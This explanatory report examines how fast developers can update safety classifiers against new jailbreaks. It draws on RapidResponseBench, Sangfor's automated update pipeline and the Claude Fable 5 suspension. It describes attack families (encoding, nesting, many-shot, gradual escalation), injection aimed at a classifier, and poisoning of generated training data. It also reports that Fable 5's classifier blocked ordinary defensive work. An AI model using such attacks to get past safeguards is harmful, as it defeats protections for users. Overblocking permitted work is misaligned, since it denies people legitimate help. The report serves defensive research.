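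The base model also matters. Sharma and colleagues got their best results by starting from a version of Haiku without chat or safety training. They think safety training gives a model a broader idea of harm, which conflicts with the narrow definition in the constitution.

For an attack on a new subject, a developer would add a category to the rules, preferably along with the closest harmless topics. For an attack that uses a new disguise, the developer would add the disguise to the methods for rewriting examples, including harmless ones. This method comes last in the list because the classifier must be retrained and recalibrated in both cases.

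Sharma and colleagues warn that poor examples of attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that generated attacks get harmful answers from a model without safety training. They also used a language model to invent new attacks for their first prototype, but left that data out of the next version because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories.

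Sharma and colleagues say that editing the constitution allows rapid adaptation, but they didn't measure the speed. They did show that the method can serve more than one purpose. They trained one set of classifiers on a broad constitution about weapons of mass destruction and a later set on a different constitution about chemical weapons. On an automated test, the later set cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Because the test included attack styles they had left out of training, this result is good evidence that the method can produce a strong classifier.

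Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the week of a public demonstration in February 2025 so that participants could look for jailbreaks in a fixed system. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence of how quickly classifiers can be updated.

### Generating variants of an attack

Peng and colleagues generated variants from a successful attack, a process they call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model the attack and a different harmful request, then had it summarize the attack's strategy and apply it to the new request. They made 1,000 attempts for each family of attacks, spread evenly over many harmful requests. Varying the topic while keeping the strategy the same should help the classifier learn the strategy. If it saw only one attack about identity theft, it might learn to block questions about identity theft instead.

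Variant generation and automated red teaming both use a language model to write attacks, but variant generation stays close to an attack that has already worked, while automated red teaming looks for new kinds.

Some of the variants were poor. One was supposed to be a question about how to make a bomb, but it came out as a question about how to make an emergency warning signal from household materials. If the developer labels a prompt like that as an attack, the classifier learns to block questions about emergency planning.

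### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues tested the fixes on RapidResponseBench, a benchmark they built. It has six families of attacks, each in an original and an altered version. They based the updates only on original versions and used the altered ones to simulate an attacker who adjusts a method after a developer blocks it.

| Family | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
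| Automatic refinement | A language model rewrites a request until it works | Adds translation, misspellings and stray characters |
| Nesting | Hides the request in a table or a piece of code | Hides it in a paragraph |
| Changed rules | Asks the model to answer with a warning instead of refusing | Adds another instruction about the form of the answer |
| Many examples | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
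| Gradual escalation | Works toward the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Encoding | Writes the request in code | Uses a different code |

The guarded models were GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, screened only the user's input to each model, before the model answered. Each attack family supplied three sets of attacks, one for updating the classifier, one for testing it on the original attack and one for testing it on altered versions. The sets used different harmful requests, so a classifier couldn't pass by memorizing topics. Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

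One of the attacks failed completely until the researchers adapted it to influence the classifier as well as the guarded model. Llama Guard 2 is a fine-tuned language model and still has some tendency to follow instructions in the text it judges. Developers updating this kind of classifier should probably test for that weakness too.

The fifth method adds a short reminder to the guarded model's prompt, after the user's text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these reminders and revised them until they stopped a given attack without making the guarded model refuse a similar harmless prompt.

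| Method | Original attacks | Altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Success rate down 99.6% after one example per family | Success rate down 93.6% after one example per family |
| Text patterns | Success rate cut more than 15-fold after one example per family | Much weaker than on the originals |
| Classifier on embeddings | Improved with more examples | Much weaker than on the originals |
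| Examples in the classifier's prompt | Improved with more examples | Lost less than patterns or embeddings |
| Reminder in the guarded model's prompt | Improved with more examples | Sometimes better than on the originals |

The percentages are reductions from the success rate before the update. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before, about 4 would still succeed in their original form and about 64 in their altered form. The result for altered attacks is still a large improvement, though about 16 times as many succeed as in the original form.

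Fine-tuning also increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts the least. This comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned classifier was trained on WildChat prompts, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on.

Peng and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from the variants. When they fine-tuned the classifier on one observed attack per family and no variants, the original and altered attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%. When they had fewer variants, they repeated the examples until the dataset was just as large, so the additional improvement must have come from the variety of the examples rather than more training.

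Other methods benefited less from additional variants. Attack success rates roughly halved for text patterns and embeddings, and barely changed for the reminder, which had started out ahead of both patterns and fine-tuning. A more capable generator helped the fine-tuned classifier somewhat. Going from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though not steadily with each step up in capability. A developer in a hurry would probably do better to generate many variants with a decent model than to wait for a few from the best one.

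### Why fine-tuning beat text patterns

Text patterns did well on the original attacks because automated attacks often reuse the same wording. But an altered attack can use the same method with different characters. For example, a pattern written for requests in one code won't match requests in another, and a pattern for requests hidden in a table won't match requests hidden in a paragraph.

Peng and colleagues probably made this worse by having Claude revise any pattern that matched a harmless prompt. This kept false positives down, but it also pushed the patterns toward details that appeared only in the observed attacks. More variants could add patterns to the list, but each pattern still recognized text only by its characters.

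Llama Guard 2's earlier language training gave it some basis for treating a misspelled word like the correct one, or for matching prompts that made the same unusual request in different words. Fine-tuning on varied attacks and harmless prompts could build on that training. This could explain why it benefited more from variants, although the researchers didn't test the cause directly.

A text pattern may still be the better choice for the first hour. If people are copying an exact prompt from a public forum, a pattern can block it while the fine-tuned classifier is in training or testing.

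### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance and didn't design them to beat the updated classifiers, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works. In Google's tests of Gemini, for example, the retrained model resisted old attacks much better than new ones optimized against it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might find ways to exploit it. The 93.6% figure is therefore better evidence of protection against casual changes to an attack than against a determined attacker.

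Each classifier also learned all of the attack families in a single update. Developers of live products usually have to add attacks one at a time, and each update could make the classifier worse at detecting earlier attacks. The experiment couldn't test for this because it updated each classifier only once.

The researchers also assumed that someone could identify successful attacks after the guarded model had answered, and they used correctly labeled examples for the updates. In practice, a developer may not notice an attack for some time, or may mistake an unusual harmless prompt for one. The researchers note that this approach is riskier when a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

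All three guarded models are more than two years old, and the effect of their age is hard to predict. Newer models can understand more elaborate disguises, which gives attackers more options, but developers also have better models for writing variants and building classifiers.

The results support the claim that a developer can improve a classifier with very little information about an attack. They can't show that this is faster than retraining the guarded model on the same variants, because the experiment measured speed by the number of examples a method needed, not the hours it took, and none of the methods changed the guarded model's weights.

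### Later tests

Anthropic has since tested variant generation on attacks written by people. It split about 16,000 prompts from the human testing that Sharma and colleagues had organized into an earlier and a later half, then trained a classifier on variants generated from the earlier half. On the later half, the classifier reduced the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is more realistic in one important way, because bounty hunters had spent weeks looking for weaknesses and the later prompts included whatever they had moved on to. However, none of them had tried to beat the updated classifier. The earlier half also contained about 8,000 prompts, compared with one example per family in Peng and colleagues' headline result. The test shows that variant generation can work on a large archive of human attacks, but it is weaker evidence about a developer's first response to an attack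 it has seen only once.

The method is also used in practice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists it as one of the company's techniques for responding to newly discovered jailbreaks, and notes that it reduces the success of the original attacks more than that of altered versions. Sangfor also relied on generated examples to update its own classifier.

New examples aren't always enough, even with good variants. Cunningham and colleagues needed an exchange classifier because the old output classifier didn't take the request as input, and more training data couldn't change that.

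*DARWIN* (2026) goes further toward an adaptive test by continuously training a classifier against an automated attacker that develops new strategies. This addresses part of the problem with fixed attacks. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other classifier in the comparison. But that average was measured on existing benchmarks, not against people trying to beat the finished classifier, and it doesn't include the harmless requests that the classifier blocked.

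Automatic updates also give attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt the generated training data so that the updated classifier blocks harmless requests or misses attacks it should have learned to catch.

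## How long have real updates taken?

Peng and colleagues' experiment left out hours and dates, and some of the best public evidence on these comes from two products in 2026. Sangfor timed each stage of the updates to its classifier. Anthropic replaced a classifier on Claude Fable 5 during an 18-day dispute with the US government. The dates of that dispute are public, but the new classifier's training time isn't.

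### One update at Sangfor

Since April 2026, Sangfor has made most of its classifier updates with Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), which Ming and colleagues described in August. Two of the paper's eight authors work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there, so the paper largely reports a vendor's measurements of its own product. The researchers released their test sets, so outsiders can check the scores, but they can't check how many hours the updates took.

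| Stage | Who or what does it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the threat and describe it | Sangfor's security staff | 2 hours |
| Write about 4,000 training examples | Language models | 5 hours |
| Check and rebalance the examples | Language models and the deployed classifier | 3 hours |
| Fine-tune the classifier | Eight H100 chips | 6 hours |
| **Total** | | **16 hours** |
| Corrective training, if needed | The same chips | 8 more hours |

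In the confirmation stage, the staff write a description of the threat, define the line between harmful and harmless, and attach at least 30 examples. All the later stages use this description, so a mistake in it would affect the whole round. Ming and colleagues keep the human step because it makes poisoning the training data harder for an attacker.

The 16 hours don't include the time it takes to find those 30 examples.

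**Generation.** A language model works out rewriting rules from examples of a new disguise. It then applies them to plain requests from a store of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Each rewritten request keeps its old label, so nobody has to label it by hand. SESG discards rewrites that change the request too much, such as one in classical Chinese that now reads like a real question about history.

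For a new subject, the model imitates the examples and varies the details, for instance by changing poker to baccarat. Here every harmless example, such as a question about how banks detect illegal money flows, has to closely resemble a harmful one so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag every mention of gambling.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 share the writing, partly because any one model refuses some of these requests.

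Another step checks each label against rules drawn from the staff's description. A general question like "is this harmful?" works poorly because a betting guide and a warning against betting use nearly the same words. SESG sends bad examples back for repair and keeps the rest of the batch.

### Why the classifier's mistakes decide what it learns next

After checking, SESG runs the deployed classifier eight times on each example. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. The rest count as easy. SESG keeps every hard example and only some of the easy ones.

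A classifier facing a new threat usually errs in one direction, so training on a balanced batch would spend much of the effort on examples it already handles well. Sangfor's original version caught only 42.6% of the harmful gambling requests in the test set. On role-play, it caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless prompts.

Training only on the mistakes would tilt the classifier the other way, so SESG adds some easy examples for each label:

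easy examples kept = min(ρ × hard examples, easy examples available)

ρ is 0.5 for the label that the classifier handles better and 0.25 for the other. Suppose 1,200 harmful examples and 400 harmless ones are hard for the classifier. If there are enough easy examples to choose from, SESG adds 300 harmful and 200 harmless ones, for totals of 1,500 and 600. The ratio of harmful to harmless examples falls from 3 to 2.5, which is a mild correction.

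Ming and colleagues tested it by training on different selections from the same batches. They report F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 100 × 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful cases the classifier catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of harmless cases it flags.

| Examples kept | Gambling: examples | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: examples | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
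| All | 4,000 | 97.32 | 4,000 | 98.46 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.06 | 1,674 | 89.37 |
| Hard, plus more easy ones on the weaker side | 2,980 | 94.00 | 2,368 | 97.26 |
| Hard, plus more easy ones on the stronger side | 2,740 | 98.61 | 2,235 | 98.44 |

Leaving out the easy examples lowered performance by eight or nine points. But keeping the whole batch worked about as well as SESG's selection, so the main benefit of the selection is a smaller training set. Later rounds also have less data to train on, because SESG reuses the selected examples in each one.

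### Why each round starts from the base model

SESG retrains from the base model on everything it has kept so that the classifier doesn't forget old threats, and this seems to work. The score on classical Chinese was 96.65 after the update for classical Chinese and 96.24 five updates later.

Updates with this method take longer as the training data accumulates. SESG keeps 50–70% of each batch, or 2,000 to 2,800 examples. At seven threats a month, roughly the rate Sangfor reached, these additions would double the original 200,000 records in about a year. If training time grows in proportion to the data, the six-hour stage would then take about twelve hours.

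After training, SESG tests the new version, which moves on to release if it passes. If its F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data and tries again, which would repeat about 14 of the 16 hours. If the F1 is at least 90 but too low to pass, or if the classifier has become much worse on an old threat, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the classifier answers each example eight times. Training rewards correct labels, penalizes missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, and gives the most weight to examples the classifier still gets wrong.

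In the two rounds that needed it, this corrective stage raised the score on classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65 and on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44, both above the required 95.

### Scores before and after

The table gives F1 for the six threats in the order SESG learned them. The first column of scores, calculated from the size of each test set, is for an imaginary classifier that flags everything.

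| Threat | Flag everything | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 69.8 | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| Territorial misinformation | 69.4 | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 82.1 | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Gambling | 64.2 | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 79.7 | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
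| Mathematical symbols | 62.4 | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The improvements are large, and some of the starting scores were worse than they look. The original version scored 84.13 on role-play, where a classifier that blocked every prompt would have scored 79.7 (see the flag-everything column).

The test sets probably make the original version look weaker than it was on ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues drew them from production and describe them as attacks that got past the classifier and harmless requests that it wrongly flagged. The sets can't consist only of its failures, though, because the original version caught nearly all the role-play attacks. The set for dangerous safety advice is also small, with 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases, so a score of 99.22 there means two mistakes.

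The team also tested the classifier on three attacks from published research that use similar disguises. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so F1 can be converted into the share of attacks caught. The share caught rose from 60% to about 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for role-play, and from 56% to 86% for symbolic logic. These gains are good evidence that the classifier learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic. But about one in seven of the symbolic-logic attacks still got through, even though the F1 score for that set was 92.36.

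The updates did little harm to general performance:

| General benchmark | Original version | After six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.29 | 88.46 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.52 | 86.60 |
| XSTest | 79.74 | 82.68 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 77.00 | 76.76 |
| CHiSafetyBench | 88.54 | 91.55 |
| S-Eval | 93.72 | 94.70 |

The scores varied more between updates than the first and last scores suggest. On the OpenAI moderation set, the gambling update lowered the classifier's score from 77.75 to 73.76, and later updates recovered most of the loss. SESG's release test covers only the new threat and the earlier ones the classifier has learned, so it wouldn't have blocked an update that caused an even larger drop on a general benchmark.

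### Little protection in advance

Learning several disguises prepared Sangfor's classifier only slightly better for the next. After five updates on other threats, its score on mathematical symbols had risen from 57.95 to 68.67, about six points better than flagging everything. An update on mathematical symbols then raised the score to 97.00. Scores on the other threats followed the same pattern, rising three to nine points from earlier updates and 11 to 74 from their own.

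The corrective stage in the role-play round made the classifier worse at spotting mathematical symbols, a threat it hadn't yet trained on. Its score on them fell from 73.19 to 68.67, while its scores on all the threats it had already learned went up.

Using a bigger classifier didn't remove the need for updates either. Ming and colleagues repeated the six rounds with three other base models. Before the updates, the largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.74 on mathematical symbols and 20.32 on territorial misinformation. Afterward, it scored 98.43 and 99.46.

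The scores probably understate how much protection carries over, because Sangfor picked threats that had got past the classifier in use at the time. If an earlier update had prepared the classifier for a new attack, that attack would not have been among the six. Still, a developer who relies on updates should expect to be exposed to each new kind of attack until an update for that kind is ready.

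### Comparison with manual updates and AdaptiveGuard

Before SESG, Sangfor's staff labeled new examples by hand, fine-tuned the classifier, studied its failures and repeated the process until the classifier was good enough. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues say that SESG takes roughly a fifth of the time, but that is true only in comparison with the slowest manual updates (a 16-hour round takes 18% as long as a 90-hour update). A 24-hour round would take 60% as long as a 40-hour manual update.

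The staff used to handle three or four threats a month. SESG closed 14 in two months, or seven a month, so output about doubled. That's a smaller improvement than the one in hours, which fits the researchers' view that engineering no longer limits the pace.

The 16 hours don't include the time an attack is in use before anyone spots it or the release review at the end, so the full response could take much longer.

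AdaptiveGuard uses low-rank adaptation, a lighter kind of update. It was sometimes faster than SESG, but its final score was lower on all six threats:

| Threat | AdaptiveGuard | SESG, after six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.59 | 96.24 |
| Territorial misinformation | 18.80 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.05 | 99.22 |
| Gambling | 86.35 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 94.49 | 97.87 |
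| Mathematical symbols | 92.52 | 97.00 |

AdaptiveGuard updates itself when it detects unusual-looking input. Texts about territory and household safety look ordinary, so it never started an update for them. The two worst results therefore have little to do with the speed or quality of its training. For the other four threats, it marked only 20–60% of the examples as unusual, but the researchers still gave it SESG's whole batch.

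On the three disguises, AdaptiveGuard came within about five points of SESG. I think a developer in a hurry could reasonably release a light update like this first and replace it with a fuller one the next day. Ming and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### The threat that SESG couldn't close

Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update. SESG resolved 14 of them without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text for training language models. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, so they produced poor training data. After two failures, SESG handed the problem back to the staff.

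An attacker can choose which language to use. If the developer's models write that language badly but the guarded model understands it well enough to answer, generating more training examples won't help much. Someone has to find or write good ones, which makes the update as slow as manual work.

SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, because nearly all of Sangfor's client traffic takes that form. Its timings don't cover attacks that build up over a long conversation.

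### Fast updates for any policy

One of the six threats, territorial-sovereignty misinformation, is political. It covers false claims about which country a place belongs to, often included in a trivial question. One example is a question about hot pot in Chongqing, worded as if the city were part of South Korea.

That example is silly, but a rule about who owns which territory can also cover real disputes. Sangfor's broader list of harms includes denying fundamental state institutions and spreading disinformation that damages the country's international standing. Ming and colleagues say the list reflects the content rules of the jurisdiction where the classifier operates.

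Territorial misinformation also had the largest test set of the six, with 2,034 harmful and 1,795 harmless cases, and by far the largest improvement. A company can apparently use the same process it uses for attacks on a bank's chatbot to teach a classifier to block a new political subject in less than a day, whether or not blocking it is good policy.

It also makes one of the paper's comparisons less impressive. None of the eight open-source classifiers the researchers tested scored above 27.05 on this threat, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.88. But Meta presumably didn't design Llama Guard to block false claims about Chinese territory, so its low score reflects a different policy more than a failure to detect attacks.

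### Claude Fable 5: 18 days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026, with strong safeguards. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
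| By June 11 | Amazon researchers find a way around Fable 5's safeguards and tell Anthropic |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington end without a deal |
| June 26 | The government allows some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
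| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The government learned of the bypass when Jassy mentioned it on a White House call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. Officials asked him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By the next morning, at least five other companies had also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

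A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

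### How serious was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak. It says the technique reached only Fable 5's safety margin and gave access only to routine defensive work. To support this, it ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

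Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's reaction seemed out of line with the findings.

Officials described a much worse problem in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though Semafor couldn't establish what the evidence was.

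I lean toward Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers obtained, because its claim is specific and other people can test it, while the officials have given no public evidence for their broader claim. Anthropic did have an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, and its tests don't show what a more determined user could have obtained with the same technique.

The disagreement about severity matters for speed because a developer who thinks a bypass is minor has little reason to hurry. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic has since started drafting shared criteria for judging the severity of jailbreaks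 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### Could any update have met the government's demand?

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan contrast this with the view of many AI security experts that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. Sacks, however, wrote that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved".

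Both could be right, because they describe different problems. Blocking one reported technique is a fairly ordinary classifier update, but no developer has managed to block every technique, including those nobody has found yet.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had said from the start that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, though testers had spent thousands of hours in total on the model's safeguards before release without finding one. Amazon researchers found a narrower bypass within about two days of the release.

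The government lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed the specific bypass and made some promises about future cooperation. If the reports about the government's earlier demand were accurate, it settled for much less.

### The new classifier

Anthropic says it trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

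The 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts Anthropic made or how much it varied them. The figure is for "the specific technique" in the report, so Fable 5's new classifier may well do worse against altered versions of the attack, as Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier did.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful evidence for the safeguards as a whole, though it was reported by the company whose safeguards were being tested. It is weak evidence about the effect of the update, because CAISI gave the old version the same praise.

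Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes the more basic criticism that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, because the new classifier only detects the request and sends it elsewhere. The article adds that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing against undiscovered techniques. "Nothing" is probably too strong, since Sangfor's updates carried over to similar published attacks. But Sangfor's results on mathematical symbols suggest that the claim is mostly right about attacks of a different kind.

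Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and that the company will keep working to reduce these mistakes. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked ordinary defensive work, according to Johnson in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

### What took 18 days?

Eighteen days passed between the export controls and their removal. Anthropic trained the classifier during that time, but it hasn't published how long the training took. That period also included the review of the Amazon report, CAISI's testing and the negotiations. The dates are consistent with a training round that took a day or less, like Sangfor's, or one that took two weeks.

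Approval seems to have taken much of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

Mythos 5 is a rough comparison. Anthropic describes the new classifier as a safeguard for Fable 5, but even a limited set of US organizations waited 14 days to get Mythos 5 back. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. So a large part of the delay probably had nothing to do with training a classifier.

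The next dispute could take much more or less time, because the government had no settled procedure for this one. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the controls hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one.

The time a fix takes can also differ from the time the public is exposed. Anthropic knew about the bypass by June 11 and the public got the repaired system on July 1, so the fix took at least 20 days to reach users. But the public was exposed for less than four days, because Fable 5 was shut down on the night of June 12, before the new classifier was released.

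A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. A faster update might have helped if Anthropic had started when Amazon first reported the problem. Once the 90-minute deadline began, it was too late to train one; Sangfor's training stage alone takes six hours. In 90 minutes, a developer can lower a threshold, add a text pattern or switch the model off.

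## How are new attacks noticed in time to respond?

Sangfor's 16 hours start after its staff have at least 30 examples of a new attack. Someone has to notice the attack first, which is hard because a jailbreak that gets past the classifier doesn't trigger an alert.

Response time has four stages:

1. Detection lasts from the first use of the attack until the developer has an example of it.
2. Review lasts until someone looks at the example and decides how urgent it is.
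3. Building the fix covers writing training examples and training the classifier.
4. Testing and release lasts until the fix is running for users.

The table's figures are invented except for the build times, which match Sangfor's. The midpoint of Sangfor's range for manual updates is 65 hours, and an automated round takes about 16 hours.

| Stage | Hours with a manual build | Hours with an automated build |
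|---|---|---|
| Detection | 72 | 72 |
| Waiting for review | 12 | 12 |
| Building the fix | 65 | 16 |
| Testing and release | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | **173** | **124** |

Automation shortens the build by 75% but the whole response by only 28%, or 49 hours. Even with an instant build, the response would still take 108 hours. The developer could save the same 49 hours by noticing the attack after 23 hours instead of 72.

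### How fast the attack spreads

The harm done before the fix depends on how often people use the attack, as well as how long it keeps working:

harm = h × ∫ r(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

Here r(t) is the number of successful uses per hour, h is the average harm per use and T is the response time. These three attacks are also invented:

| Pattern of use | Successful uses in 173 hours | Successful uses in 124 hours | Reduction |
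|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10 an hour | 1,730 | 1,240 | 28% |
| Starts at 1 an hour and doubles every day | 5,090 | 1,210 | 76% |
| Starts at 100 an hour and halves every day | 3,440 | 3,370 | 2% |

Building a classifier update faster helps most against a spreading attack, because the hours it saves are those of heaviest use. It barely helps when many people copy an attack from a forum and soon lose interest, since about 88% of the uses in that example come before the developer notices the attack. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may need it for only one evening, in which case no update would arrive in time.

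### How a fixed classifier decays

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) argue for a separate classifier because, they say, retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. They don't measure how long either kind of update takes, but they do measure what happens to a classifier when nobody updates it.

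The researchers needed dated attacks for this. They couldn't use a provider's real traffic because of privacy rules, so they reconstructed the spread of jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. They collected 76 jailbreaks and a record of the votes from copies of the site archived between February and December 2023. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half the draws were weighted toward jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known ones. The rest were weighted toward jailbreaks gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest methods.

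This produced about 3,000 attack prompts. The researchers added about 900 from other online sources, mostly relabeled by hand, and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat. They paired nearly all the jailbreaks with different harmful requests so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing common phrases.

A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The later rate is still low, but it is more than 25 times the original.

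The decay would probably be faster against people trying to beat the classifier, which the researchers assumed nobody was doing. Their data also can't show how long a new attack goes unnoticed, because they counted each jailbreak from JailbreakChat as new on the day its votes peaked and ignored any earlier use.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Piet and colleagues found that regular retraining prevented nearly all of this decay, even without new human labels. Each week, the existing classifier labeled that week's prompts as harmful or harmless. The researchers added the prompts to the training data with those labels, then trained a new classifier to label the next week's prompts.

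| Training | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| First month only | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with correct labels for every prompt | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 0.3% |

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Last week's classifier could still recognize most of this week's attacks, so its labels were nearly always right.

It worked much less well when the classifier started with only one week of human labels. At a 0.3% false-positive rate, the classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, compared with 0.2% when it was retrained on correct labels. With monthly retraining, it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% it missed without retraining. To save computation, the researchers also tried keeping only the half of the new data that the classifier was least sure about, but the resulting classifier did slightly worse than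 one that was never retrained.

Self-labeling can't teach a classifier about an attack that it doesn't recognize at all. The classifier labels such an attack harmless, and the next version trains on that mistake. Self-labeling is an easy way to keep up with gradual change, but the developer needs another way to discover new kinds of attack.

### Looking for unusual success

AdaptiveGuard looked for unusual text, but it never detected two of Sangfor's six threats. Piet and colleagues looked for unusual success instead, because a universal jailbreak should make a model answer many kinds of harmful request that it would normally refuse, even if the jailbreak's text looks ordinary.

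A method called active monitoring starts with exchanges in which an automated moderation tool classified the model's answer as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then combines the jailbreak with each of ten other harmful requests, all about different kinds of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

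Counting the kinds of harm in the answers helps exclude prompts that work for only one request. When another request is substituted into such a prompt, the model often answers the original one again, so all ten answers contain the same kind of harm.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a 1% false-positive rate. On these familiar attacks, the regularly retrained classifier did better. The order reversed when the researchers tried two types of machine-generated attack that weren't in the data:

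| Machine-generated attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

These percentages cover only attacks that produced harmful answers. Active monitoring still missed about half of one type, mostly because the language model had trouble separating the jailbreak from the request when part of the text was nonsense.

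The method can also detect an attack only after it has worked. Piet and colleagues expect a popular jailbreak to be caught soon after its first use, because each further use is another chance to notice it, so active monitoring is better suited to attacks that spread than to ones a single person keeps secret. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts, because its false-positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining.

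### When the model reviews its own conversation

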